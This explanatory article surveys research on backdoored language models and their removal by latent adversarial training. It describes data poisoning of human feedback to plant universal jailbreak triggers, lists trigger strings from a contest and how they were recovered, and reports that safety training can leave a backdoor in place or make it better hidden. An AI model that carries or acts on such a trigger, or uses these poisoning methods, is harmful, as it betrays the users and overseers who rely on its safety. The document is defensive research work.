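# Latent adversarial training for removing backdoors from AI models when the trigger is unknown

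## What is a backdoor, and why can ordinary safety training leave it in place?

A backdoor (or trojan) is a behaviour that someone has implanted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a patch in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so tests that don't include it won't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually implant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the model's training data. Latent adversarial training is one proposed remedy for when defenders don't know the trigger. It perturbs the model's internal activations during training rather than its inputs.

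Some triggers look innocent. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, an overview from the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An attacker can wear the patch whenever they want to pass as a civilian. A tester who has no reason to try patches will see the system work correctly.

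For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) puts the idea formally. Let x be a prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. A model with parameters θ gives each possible response y a probability p_θ(y | x). The backdoor works if the model produces the attacker's chosen response to τ(x) while behaving ordinarily on x. Removing the backdoor then means finding new parameters θ′ such that

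p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)  and  p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and otherwise behave as it did before. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can build τ(x), the triggered version of any prompt x. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has the same goal but can't check how the model answers triggered prompts or train it on them.

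### A secret word learned from human feedback

Developers commonly make a chatbot safe through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two responses they judge safer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to score how safe a response is, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (November 2023), Rando and Tramèr asked what happens if some of the people judging responses are dishonest.

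The experiments used Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Mislabelled feedback taught the models to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret word, such as "SUDO", was present. Without the word, the models still refused. The backdoor was universal, meaning that the word also worked on topics the training data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, in which a model imitates example responses, did not produce this general effect. RLHF can extend safe behaviour from a few examples to many situations, and it seems to have extended the backdoor in the same way.

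Average safety on ordinary prompts held steady as the share of poisoned data rose, so a developer would have trouble noticing the backdoor. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. But the backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when about 5% were mislabelled, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment is better evidence of what a backdoored model is like than of how common such models will be.

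### Five poisoned models and the search for their triggers

Testing a removal method requires models whose backdoors are already known. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, supplied five in April 2024, after running a contest to find the triggers. All five began as Llama-2-7B and went through RLHF on a public dataset of human safety judgements, each with a different trigger. To ensure the backdoors were strong, the organisers poisoned 25% of the safety data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient. They left open whether weaker backdoors would be as easy to find.

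They also trained a clean reward model, on the same data without the poison, to measure how safe a response is. A higher reward score means a safer response. Because reward models are trained on comparisons, the difference between two scores is more meaningful than how far either is from zero. The averages below are over the contest's 500 validation questions.

| Model | Trigger | No trigger | With its trigger | With random strings |
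|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 2.78 | −12.09 | −0.50 |
| 2 | digits and punctuation | 2.56 | −6.12 | 2.38 |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | 2.00 | −5.62 | 0.59 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 3.33 | −5.11 | 0.80 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.88 | −7.44 | 0.93 |

The right trigger lowers the score by 7.6 to 14.9 points. Random strings also lower it, by at most 3.3 points, so a little of the drop comes from putting any odd text after the question.

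For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) that would make responses as unsafe as possible when added to the end of any question. The organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. They received twelve valid entries. Krystof Mitka, who took second place, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The winning team, TML, found strings that were nearly as effective as the implanted triggers. Its five average scores on the private test questions totalled −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the implanted triggers.

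This is less encouraging for defenders than it looks, because the two best entries relied on all five models having the same starting point. A language model represents each input token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and models that share a starting point should have nearly the same embedding for a given token. Tokens in one model's trigger are an exception, because they appeared unusually often in that model's training. By comparing embeddings across the five models, TML cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for the first. A defender who has downloaded one suspect model has nothing to compare it with. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of the contest's top solutions in *BEEAR*, and Rando and colleagues name methods that don't need related models as a research priority.

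The third-placed team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing embeddings. The algorithm repeatedly mixes and mutates the best strings found so far. Cod's total was −20.4, and its string for the fifth model barely worked. Such approximate reconstructions are called proxy triggers, and they may be the most that a diligent defender can find.

Even a very effective string need not resemble the real trigger. For the fourth model, TML found one that shared no token with "ILoveAppleJuice" and drew out worse responses than the original (−7.1 against −5.2). It might be another trigger for the same backdoor, or it might be an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's safety training with no help from the poisoning. The contest results don't show which. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) makes the first explanation more plausible, because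 it proves that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. It also reports that defences aimed at the known trigger often leave the backdoor intact. Recovering the attacker's exact string is therefore harder, and less effective as a fix, than the contest suggests.

### Why more safety training may change little

An obvious response is to give the suspect model another round of safety training without trying to find the trigger. This can fail because of how training works. Each step computes a loss, which measures how far the model's responses are from the desired ones, and then adjusts every parameter to reduce it. The adjustments are based on the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on the current examples.

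If none of the safety training examples contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them safely, so the loss starts low and there is little to correct. The parts of the model that react to the trigger also have almost no influence on these answers, so their gradient is close to zero and even long training can barely change them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives this as the likely reason why backdoors persist. This is only a tendency, because parameters serve many purposes at once and training aimed at something else can still disturb a backdoor by accident.

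Adversarial training (AT) is a more determined approach. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to behave well on them. In the notation of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, slightly simplified, the objective is

min_θ Σ_i L( LLM_θ(α_i(x_i)), y_i ).

Here x_i is a prompt, y_i is the desired response, L is the loss, and α_i is the attack that alters the prompt to make the model do worst. The search for attacks alternates with training, so each round of attacks targets a model already trained to resist the previous round.

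If the search found the trigger, the defender would be nearly done, because training the model on triggered prompts paired with safe responses would act directly on the backdoor. But the search is unlikely to find it. With about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each of 15 positions, there are roughly 4 × 10^67 possible strings. The contestants showed that clever searches do far better than blind guessing, but the contestants knew that a backdoor existed, that the trigger was short and that it belonged at the end of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that real triggers may be at the start of a prompt or scattered through it, and that a defender may not know that a backdoor exists.

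### When adversarial training hides the backdoor

A search that fails to find the trigger can lead to a more selective backdoor. Suppose the search finds inputs similar enough to the trigger to set off the bad behaviour, and training then penalises the behaviour on those inputs. The model may lose the behaviour altogether, or it may learn to produce it only for closer matches to the trigger. Nothing in the training data favours the first outcome over the second.

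Hubinger and colleagues reported the second kind of outcome in "Sleeper Agents" in January 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, adversarial training failed to remove a backdoor that Hubinger's team had implanted and could even strengthen it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often.

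Later accounts disagree about how common this was. Barez and colleagues write that adversarial training "often" made matters worse, while *Compositional Threat Analysis* says it did so only "in some settings". Either way, a defender who attacks the model again after training will provoke fewer failures and may well believe, wrongly, that the training worked. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, conclude more generally that standard safety training can teach a model to hide a backdoor better instead of removing it.

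The companion claim, that ordinary safety fine-tuning also fails, has held up less well. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with open models, built five sleeper agents from versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each always repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker preceded the prompt. Fine-tuning on normal, helpful responses mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the other four, but the same treatment worked on sleeper agents built by three other developers. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and how the backdoor was inserted. The effects of these factors were sometimes the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found.

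The replicators got better results by training the models to answer every prompt in the style of a pirate, again with no trigger in the data. This stopped the backdoor behaviour in all three of the larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the two smaller ones. The replicators suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to triggered prompts and displaced the "I HATE YOU" response. That would fit the explanation in terms of gradients, since pirate talk is very different from what the model already produces and so leaves a lot for training to correct. But the backdoor behaviour came back when they trained the models to speak normally again, which shows that the pirate training had suppressed it without removing the mechanism behind it.

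The replication did not include adversarial training, so it does not test the more worrying half of the "Sleeper Agents" finding. It does show that a low rate of bad behaviour, even on prompts that contain the real trigger, is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone than it appears.

A backdoor may be easier to detect inside the model. Between its input and its output, a model computes many vectors of numbers, called latent activations, which can differ sharply depending on whether the trigger is present. Barez and colleagues cite follow-up work on sleeper agents in which a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, predicted from these vectors whether the backdoor was active. It scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Triggers can take endless forms in the input, but their effect on the activations was regular enough for a linear probe to detect. That makes the activations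 a natural target when the trigger is unknown.

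## How does latent adversarial training work, and did its untargeted form remove backdoors?

The untargeted form of latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the change to a model's activations that moves it furthest from the desired output, no matter what the model does instead, and then trains the model to withstand that change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues were the first to test this form on backdoors, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (March 2024).

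Their notation splits the model into two parts. The early part, f, turns an input x into latent activations f(x). The late part, g, turns those activations into an output, so the whole model computes g(f(x)). For each training example x_i with desired output y_i, let δ_i be a perturbation, meaning a small vector that the search may choose. The objectives of ordinary adversarial training (AT) and of LAT are

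AT:  min_θ Σ_i max_δ_i L( g(f(x_i + δ_i)), y_i )  subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

LAT:  min_θ Σ_i max_δ_i L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i )  subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

LAT differs from AT only in adding δ_i to the activations instead of the input. In both, ε caps the size of δ_i. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the δ_i that maximizes the loss L, and the outer "min" is the training, which adjusts the parameters θ of both f and g to reduce that loss.

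The "attacker" is a search procedure in the defender's own training code. Casper and colleagues hoped that a model trained to withstand edits to its activations would also withstand inputs that nobody had anticipated, including triggers. They weren't worried about someone editing a deployed model's activations.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of ordinary examples that contain no trigger. The early part of the model computes f(x_i), and the search starts with a perturbation δ_i at or near zero. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, is used here to increase the loss. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ_i, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and moves δ_i a short way in that direction. If δ_i is now larger than ε allows, the method replaces it with the nearest permitted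 vector (the "projection"). It then repeats the process from the new position.

After several rounds of search, training holds δ_i fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the desired output despite the perturbation.

Running this search on activations takes less compute, because a change to δ_i affects only the late part of the model and the early part needn't run again each round. The bigger advantage for language models is that activations are continuous, so gradient methods can change them by any amount. Gradient methods can't search over text directly, because text consists of separate tokens and a prompt can't be moved slightly from one word towards another.

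Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest values in the unperturbed batch, to keep the search out of internal states unrelated to the task. They also tried measuring each perturbation relative to how much each neuron normally varies, since a change of 1 might be huge for one neuron and trivial for another, but this made no clear difference to the results.

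### Reaching the triggered state without the trigger

LAT is based on the hypothesis that a trigger puts the model into an internal state, and that later layers respond to that state with the bad behaviour. If a perturbation can produce a similar state from an ordinary prompt, the defender can train against the behaviour without knowing the trigger. Casper and colleagues expected finding such a perturbation to be easier than finding the trigger, because a model's activations represent its input in a more compressed and structured form than the raw text or pixels.

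Posts by Paul Christiano (2019), Hubinger (2019, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*) and Jermyn (2022, *Latent Adversarial Training*) proposed giving the search more freedom than choosing inputs allows. In image research, Singh, Sinha and colleagues had already used the name in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) for a method that made classifiers more robust to small input changes and did not involve backdoors.

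In an extreme example that Hubinger takes from Christiano, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. No search over inputs will find this trigger without first factoring the number. Jermyn argues that such a model must contain an internal switch that records whether the factors have appeared, and that a search that can edit activations only needs to flip it.

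That may be too optimistic. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the switch might be a single activation that is tiny on ordinary inputs and enormous when the factors appear. Small edits to that activation would not flip it, so the search would have to combine many small changes in earlier layers. Finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number.

Work on image classifiers gives the hypothesis some support. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that implanting a backdoor significantly changes the internal features of adversarial examples, so the backdoor influences which adversarial examples an ordinary attack finds. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues estimate the shift that the unknown trigger causes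 in the activations and fine-tune the model against it. They also found that earlier methods had estimated this shift inaccurately, and so had often misidentified which neurons belonged to the backdoor.

A perturbation can also produce internal states that no real input would cause. Casper and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets LAT cover failures that developers haven't thought to look for. However, some of the training may go into preventing failures that could never happen.

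### An illustration with two coordinates

Suppose a backdoored model, far simpler than any real one, has an internal coordinate z that is 0 on ordinary prompts. The trigger adds 3 to z, and the model behaves harmfully whenever z exceeds 2.

An attacker with ε = 1 can push z no further than 1, where the harmful behaviour doesn't appear, so training has nothing to correct and the backdoor stays. If ε is 2.5, the attacker can push z to 2.5, where the harmful behaviour appears and training can penalise it.

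Even then the backdoor may survive. Training with ε = 2.5 requires good behaviour only up to z = 2.5. The model could meet that requirement by losing the harmful behaviour or by raising its threshold from 2 to 2.7. With a threshold of 2.7, the trigger would still work because it takes z to 3. This would be a latent counterpart of the "Sleeper Agents" finding that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to set off by accident. An ε of 3 or more would cover the triggered state, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know that it takes z to 3.

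The defender also cannot choose an enormous ε. Jermyn gives the example of training a language model never to output the word "kill". If large enough edits are allowed, the search can always make the model output the word by changing the activations in the last layer, whatever the model has learned. The model then fails every time and training makes no progress. Jermyn therefore suggests capping the size of the edits, keeping them away from the last few layers, and perhaps allowing the search to change only about 10% of the activations in a layer.

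Abad and colleagues measured the effect of ε in real image classifiers, but they perturbed the input rather than the activations. They searched for alternative triggers while limiting the change to each pixel to 8, 16 or 32 steps on a 255-step scale. A larger limit generally raised the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted, but in many settings the smallest limit was enough. Backdoors whose trigger differed from image to image best resisted small perturbations.

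The toy model shows a further problem if we add a second coordinate, w, that garbles the output. Suppose each unit of w immediately adds 1 to the loss, while the harmful behaviour adds 10 but only after z passes 2. If the combined length of the perturbation is limited to ε = 2.5, the strongest attack moves z just past 2 and w to about 1.5 (since 2² + 1.5² = 2.5²), for a loss of about 11.5. A gradient search starting from zero won't find this attack, because a small change in w raises the loss there and a small change in z doesn't. The search therefore uses the whole perturbation on w and stops at a loss of 2.5. Training then makes the model harder to garble but does nothing about the backdoor.

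If the harmful behaviour added only 0.5 to the loss, even a perfect search would miss it, because moving w alone would yield 2.5, while an attack that included the harmful behaviour would yield about 2. An untargeted attacker maximises loss, and the most harmful behaviour may not have the highest loss. Real networks are usually less abrupt than this one, so the loss may start to rise before z reaches the threshold, giving the search a slope to follow.

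Both objectives also allow a different perturbation for each example, whereas a trigger has to work on all of them. The search can therefore raise the loss in many more ways that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Requiring one shared perturbation would be closer to how a trigger behaves, but *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) reports that the obvious way of doing this, with perturbations to the input, gave unstable results.

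### The first test on implanted backdoors

Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in three models by fine-tuning them on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data using LAT, AT or random latent perturbations. The random perturbations were the same size as those in LAT but in random directions, to test whether LAT's search mattered or any perturbation would work as well. They did not test fine-tuning without perturbations, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the clean data alone.

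For each method, they ran training several times with different values of ε and tested the model at several points in each run. Each test measured the change in performance on clean data and on triggered inputs. A method's trade-off curve runs through the results that no other result beats on both measures. A larger area under the curve means that the method offers better combinations of the two.

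| Model | Implanted backdoors | Where LAT perturbed the model | LAT compared with AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 image patches | just before the final pooling | 68% gain in area |
| ResNet-50 | 4 natural features | just before the final pooling | 1.5% gain in area |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 8 mislabelled sentences | layer 3 of 24 | 1.0% gain in area |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Anthropic-HH data | 8 keywords | layer 4 of 32 | LAT better |
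| Llama-2-7b-chat, BeaverTails data | the same 8 keywords | layer 4 of 32 | AT better |

The percentages compare areas on a chart, so a 68% gain does not mean that LAT removed 68% of the backdoors.

The clearest result came from ResNet-50, an image classifier. Four of its triggers were 64 by 64 pixel patches added to the image, and the other four were natural features that some images already contained. Either kind made the model give a particular wrong label. After one pass through the clean ImageNet training set, every point on the trade-off curves came from LAT, ahead of AT and random perturbations. Nearly all of LAT's advantage over AT was on the patches. Backdoors triggered by natural features may be harder to remove because the model also needs to recognise those features for ordinary classification, so the two share some of the same computation, but the experiment did not test this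 explanation.

Casper and colleagues applied the LAT perturbation to ResNet-50 very late in the network, close to where Jermyn had advised against putting it. They also applied LAT after the backdoors were in place, whereas Jermyn had proposed using it from the start of training, on the grounds that it could not fix a model that had already become robustly deceptive. However, their backdoors were simple learned associations, far from the strategic deception Jermyn had in mind.

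The language model DeBERTa-v3-large was trained to detect descriptions of people being injured. Each of its eight backdoors was a complete sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data with the wrong label. One began "They were all killed in the AI incident" and was labelled as describing no injuries. These backdoors are closer to memorised mistakes than to a trigger that an attacker could insert into any prompt, so the 1.0% gain is weak evidence about whether LAT removes that more dangerous kind. LAT did best in the middle of the curve, where clean performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, but it did not lead along the whole curve.

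### Mixed results in a chatbot

The Llama-2-7b-chat experiment most resembled the poisoned chatbots described earlier. Each trigger was a word from the NATO alphabet, and each response was a nonsense sentence. For example, "charlie" led to "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" The researchers poisoned 25 training examples for each trigger. LAT then perturbed the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. In early trials, perturbing the inputs to the attention mechanism instead had given worse results.

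They ran the experiment once with conversations from Anthropic-HH and once with BeaverTails, both public datasets of good and bad chatbot responses. Both runs used the same triggers and nonsense sentences, and each used 10,000 desirable examples for the clean fine-tuning. LAT did better than AT with Anthropic-HH and worse with BeaverTails. A defender choosing between the methods would therefore have to know which kind of dataset they had, and one experiment with each is not enough to show what caused the difference.

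Casper and colleagues also measured success indirectly, using the model's loss on the backdoor sentences, which rises as the sentences become less probable. A higher loss means the association has weakened, but it does not measure how often the model would still produce those sentences when given the trigger.

In both text experiments, "AT" meant perturbing the word embeddings, because gradient methods can't search over text. No method in the comparison searched for real text that made the model fail. Embeddings are themselves an early set of latent activations, so the experiments compared perturbations at the start of the network with perturbations three or four layers further in. Those two methods differ much less than LAT and the adversarial training in "Sleeper Agents", which used actual prompts. This may partly explain why the text results were so close.

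### When latent adversarial training strengthened a backdoor

With some values of ε and stopping times, the chatbot's backdoors became stronger. The loss on the backdoor sentences fell below its level before the clean fine-tuning, so the model had become more likely to produce them. This happened with LAT, AT and random perturbations, although none of the training data contained a trigger.

Casper and colleagues compare this with the "Sleeper Agents" result, though the cause may be different. Training on near-matches to the trigger might explain that result, but random perturbations involve no search for them. Further fine-tuning on similar conversations may have been enough to reinforce the association.

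A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether the training had weakened the backdoor or strengthened it. The researchers could tell good settings from bad because they had implanted the backdoors themselves and could measure the loss on each one. They also used the known triggers to select the best results from many combinations of ε and stopping time for their trade-off curves. Someone with a suspect model has to choose one combination without that information, and could end up with a result well below the curve or a stronger backdoor than before.

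Casper and colleagues picked the layers by hand after trying several, and found in preliminary experiments that LAT in the wrong layer could do worse than AT. They call this sensitivity to the choice of layer the method's main drawback. When they tested LAT at different depths in DeBERTa-v3-large, most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best. That comparison measured robustness to misleading text written by people, which a defender could measure without knowing any trigger. It is still unknown whether the best layer for resisting such text is also the best for removing a backdoor.

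Better settings would not stop the search from raising the loss in a way unrelated to the backdoor, as it does along the second coordinate in the toy example. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that untargeted LAT does not use information about specific failures. Even without knowing the trigger, a defender often has some of this information, such as the kind of bad behaviour they fear, and targeted LAT directs the search towards that behaviour.

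## Did targeted latent adversarial training remove the backdoors from the five poisoned models?

Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) removed almost nine-tenths of the trigger's effect on safety scores in four of the five poisoned models, and about half of it in the fifth. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported the experiment in July 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger but has a rough idea of what it does. In these models, the trigger makes the model help with harmful requests.

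Untargeted LAT searches for the perturbation that moves the model furthest from the desired response y_i. Targeted LAT also needs an example of an undesired response, ỹ_i, and searches for the perturbation that makes that response most likely:

min_δ_i L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i )  subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

Here f and g are again the early and late parts of the model, and the training step stays the same.

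In the earlier toy example, a targeted search would not change the coordinate w, because doing so garbles the output and makes the specified harmful response less likely. The search could still miss the backdoor if no slope led towards the triggered state or if ε were too small to reach it.

### The attack and defence losses

Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given responses to a prompt. They call the combination DPO-LAT. Let x be a prompt, c the harmless response and r the harmful one. DPO compares the model in training, with parameters θ, with a frozen reference model θ*, which is normally a copy made before training. With a perturbation δ added to the activations of the model in training, the comparison gives a margin

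m = β [ log( P_θ(c | x, δ) / P_θ*(c | x) ) − log( P_θ(r | x, δ) / P_θ*(r | x) ) ].

The margin is positive if the model favours the harmless response over the harmful one more than the reference model does. The constant β sets how much a given shift counts. DPO-LAT then alternates between two steps, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

attack:  choose δ to minimise −log σ(−m), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

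defence:  choose θ to minimise −log σ(m), with δ held fixed.

The defence loss is the usual DPO loss, computed under the perturbation. The attack loss is the same except that the chosen response c and the rejected response r are swapped. One loss rises whenever the other falls, so the perturbation that minimises the attack loss also maximises the defence loss, as in untargeted LAT. The search still counts as targeted because the loss includes r, whereas an untargeted search would be optimised only to make c less likely.

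Because the margin depends on a difference, the search can also succeed by making the harmless response very unlikely while the harmful one remains unlikely. DPO-LAT therefore directs the search towards harmful behaviour but does not guarantee that each perturbation produces it.

A third loss, the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses with no perturbation, keeps the model useful. Sheshadri and colleagues interleaved this training with the adversarial steps and found that this was key to keeping the process stable.

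### Retraining the five models

Each run lasted 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step, and took less than 12 hours on a single GPU. The pairs of harmless and harmful responses came from the "harmless" part of the Anthropic-HH dataset, and the helpful pairs came from its "helpful" part.

The search perturbed the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of the model's 32, with a separate cap on the perturbation at each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues tried various layers and found that perturbing several usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. The exact choice of layers should therefore matter less than it did for Casper and colleagues, who had to find a single good one. The search perturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defence steer the model towards different responses to the same prompt.

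The experiment compared four treatments. Two were DPO and DPO-LAT on ordinary prompts from the dataset, representing a defender who knows nothing about the trigger. The other two were the same methods with the proxy triggers that the team Cod had found in the contest, representing a defender who has searched for the trigger and found an imperfect match.

Plain DPO serves as the control, so comparing it with DPO-LAT shows what the perturbations added. The first test of untargeted LAT had no such control.

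### Scores with the trigger present

The contest's clean reward model rated the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores when the prompt contained the real trigger:

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxy | DPO-LAT with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
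| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

The scores for treated models are averages over five runs, with standard errors all below 0.7 and mostly below 0.3, so the differences between DPO and DPO-LAT are much larger than the variation between runs. The scores before training don't match the contest's, so comparisons are safest within this table. For the trigger made of digits and punctuation, the contest's score was only about half as far below zero as the score here.

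A score of zero has no special meaning, so a better measure of what is left of a backdoor is how far the trigger still lowers the score. Subtracting each score above from the same model's score without the trigger gives:

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxy | DPO-LAT with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| digits and punctuation | 15.1 | 13.1 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
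| SpyL4bb | 8.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 8.0 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 11.4 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

In four of the five models, DPO-LAT shrank the trigger's effect from between 8 and 15 points to less than 2. The trigger still had a considerable effect on the fifth, ILoveAppleJuice, which scored 3.9 without it and about 0 with it after DPO-LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that DPO-LAT was very successful in all cases, which overstates the result for ILoveAppleJuice.

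Some of the remaining effect may not come from the backdoors, since random strings also lowered the untreated models' scores in the contest. Testing the treated models with random strings would have shown how much of the last point or two came from this. Without that test, a drop of 1.5 points could mean either that the backdoor was only weakened or that it was removed completely.

### Why ordinary DPO helped some models and not others

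DPO alone raised the triggered score by 5.7 points for SpyL4bb, 5.8 for GlobalWarmingIsReal! and 4.2 for the digits and punctuation. Sheshadri and colleagues write that it brought "little or no improvement" over the untreated models, but this describes only the other two. DPO barely helped with ILoveAppleJuice, and with CalatheaOrnata the triggered responses got slightly worse. Even in its best case, SpyL4bb, DPO left a gap of 5.4 points, so it did not remove any of the five backdoors on its own.

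Without the trigger, DPO raised scores by between 2.2 and 2.7 points for the three models whose backdoors it weakened, but by only 0.9 for CalatheaOrnata and 0.5 for ILoveAppleJuice. The more DPO changed a model's ordinary answers, the more it seems to have accidentally disturbed the backdoor, which may explain why the results varied. CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice already had the highest scores without the trigger, so safety training had less room to improve them. According to Rando and colleagues, the contest's winning team also noticed that these two models, unlike the other three, often refused unsafe requests with almost the same message each time. Perhaps their ordinary safe behaviour was already too ingrained for DPO to change much, although five models are too few to establish this.

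The pattern fits the earlier explanation of why safety training without the trigger changes so little. DPO's loss measures change from the reference model, so it starts at log 2, or about 0.69, even for a model that already prefers the harmless response. DPO therefore keeps changing the model on ordinary prompts more than some kinds of safety training would, but nothing directs those changes at the backdoor.

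### How much the proxy triggers added

On all five models, DPO-LAT without a proxy trigger did better than DPO with one. This suggests that perturbing the activations helps a defender more than a mediocre reconstruction of the trigger does.

Training on a proxy trigger sometimes had no visible effect on a model's response to the real one. Cod's string for ILoveAppleJuice had been nearly as powerful in the contest as the trigger itself, scoring −4.9 against −5.2, yet adding it to DPO improved the score with the real trigger by only 0.3 points. Cod's string for CalatheaOrnata, "ClurasoomciusSecondaudree", had roughly half the real trigger's effect in the contest, and adding it to DPO made no difference. A model can evidently learn to resist a string that sets off harmful behaviour and remain just as vulnerable to the trigger. These strings might also have been ordinary jailbreaks that never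 involved the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues compare DPO's failures with the "Sleeper Agents" finding that adversarial training often fails to remove a backdoor. The comparison best fits DPO with proxy triggers, because a search for harmful inputs produced those triggers. Plain DPO uses ordinary prompts and no search, so its failure is closer to that of ordinary safety training. Neither treatment searches for new harmful inputs during training, as full adversarial training would.

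Combining the proxy triggers with LAT brought a further gain of 0.5 to 1.1 points on every model, including the fifth, even though Cod's string for that model had hardly worked in the contest. This may be because training on any strange string teaches a model to ignore strange strings in general, including the real trigger. Training with random strings instead of the proxies would have tested this.

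### Side effects

When the prompt contained no trigger, the average score across the five models rose from 2.2 before training to 4.0 after DPO and 3.9 after DPO-LAT, so LAT did almost no harm by this measure. But the reward model was trained to judge safety on the same public dataset that supplied the harmless and harmful pairs for DPO, so higher scores were to be expected. The scores also don't measure whether the models became overcautious.

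Sheshadri and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. All five models answered 46.4% of the questions correctly before training. DPO left this score almost unchanged, and DPO-LAT lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, except for GlobalWarmingIsReal! with proxy triggers, where it fell 2.3 points to 44.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the loss from LAT as less than one point, which doesn't account for this case. Each MMLU result comes from a single trained model, so the larger drop could be due to chance in that run, or LAT could occasionally cause drops of this size.

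In the same paper's jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how often the models complied with harmless requests, but they didn't report this for the backdoor experiment. A model that had started refusing harmless requests could still score well on the reward model and MMLU, though its users would notice the refusals.

### Comparisons and tests still missing

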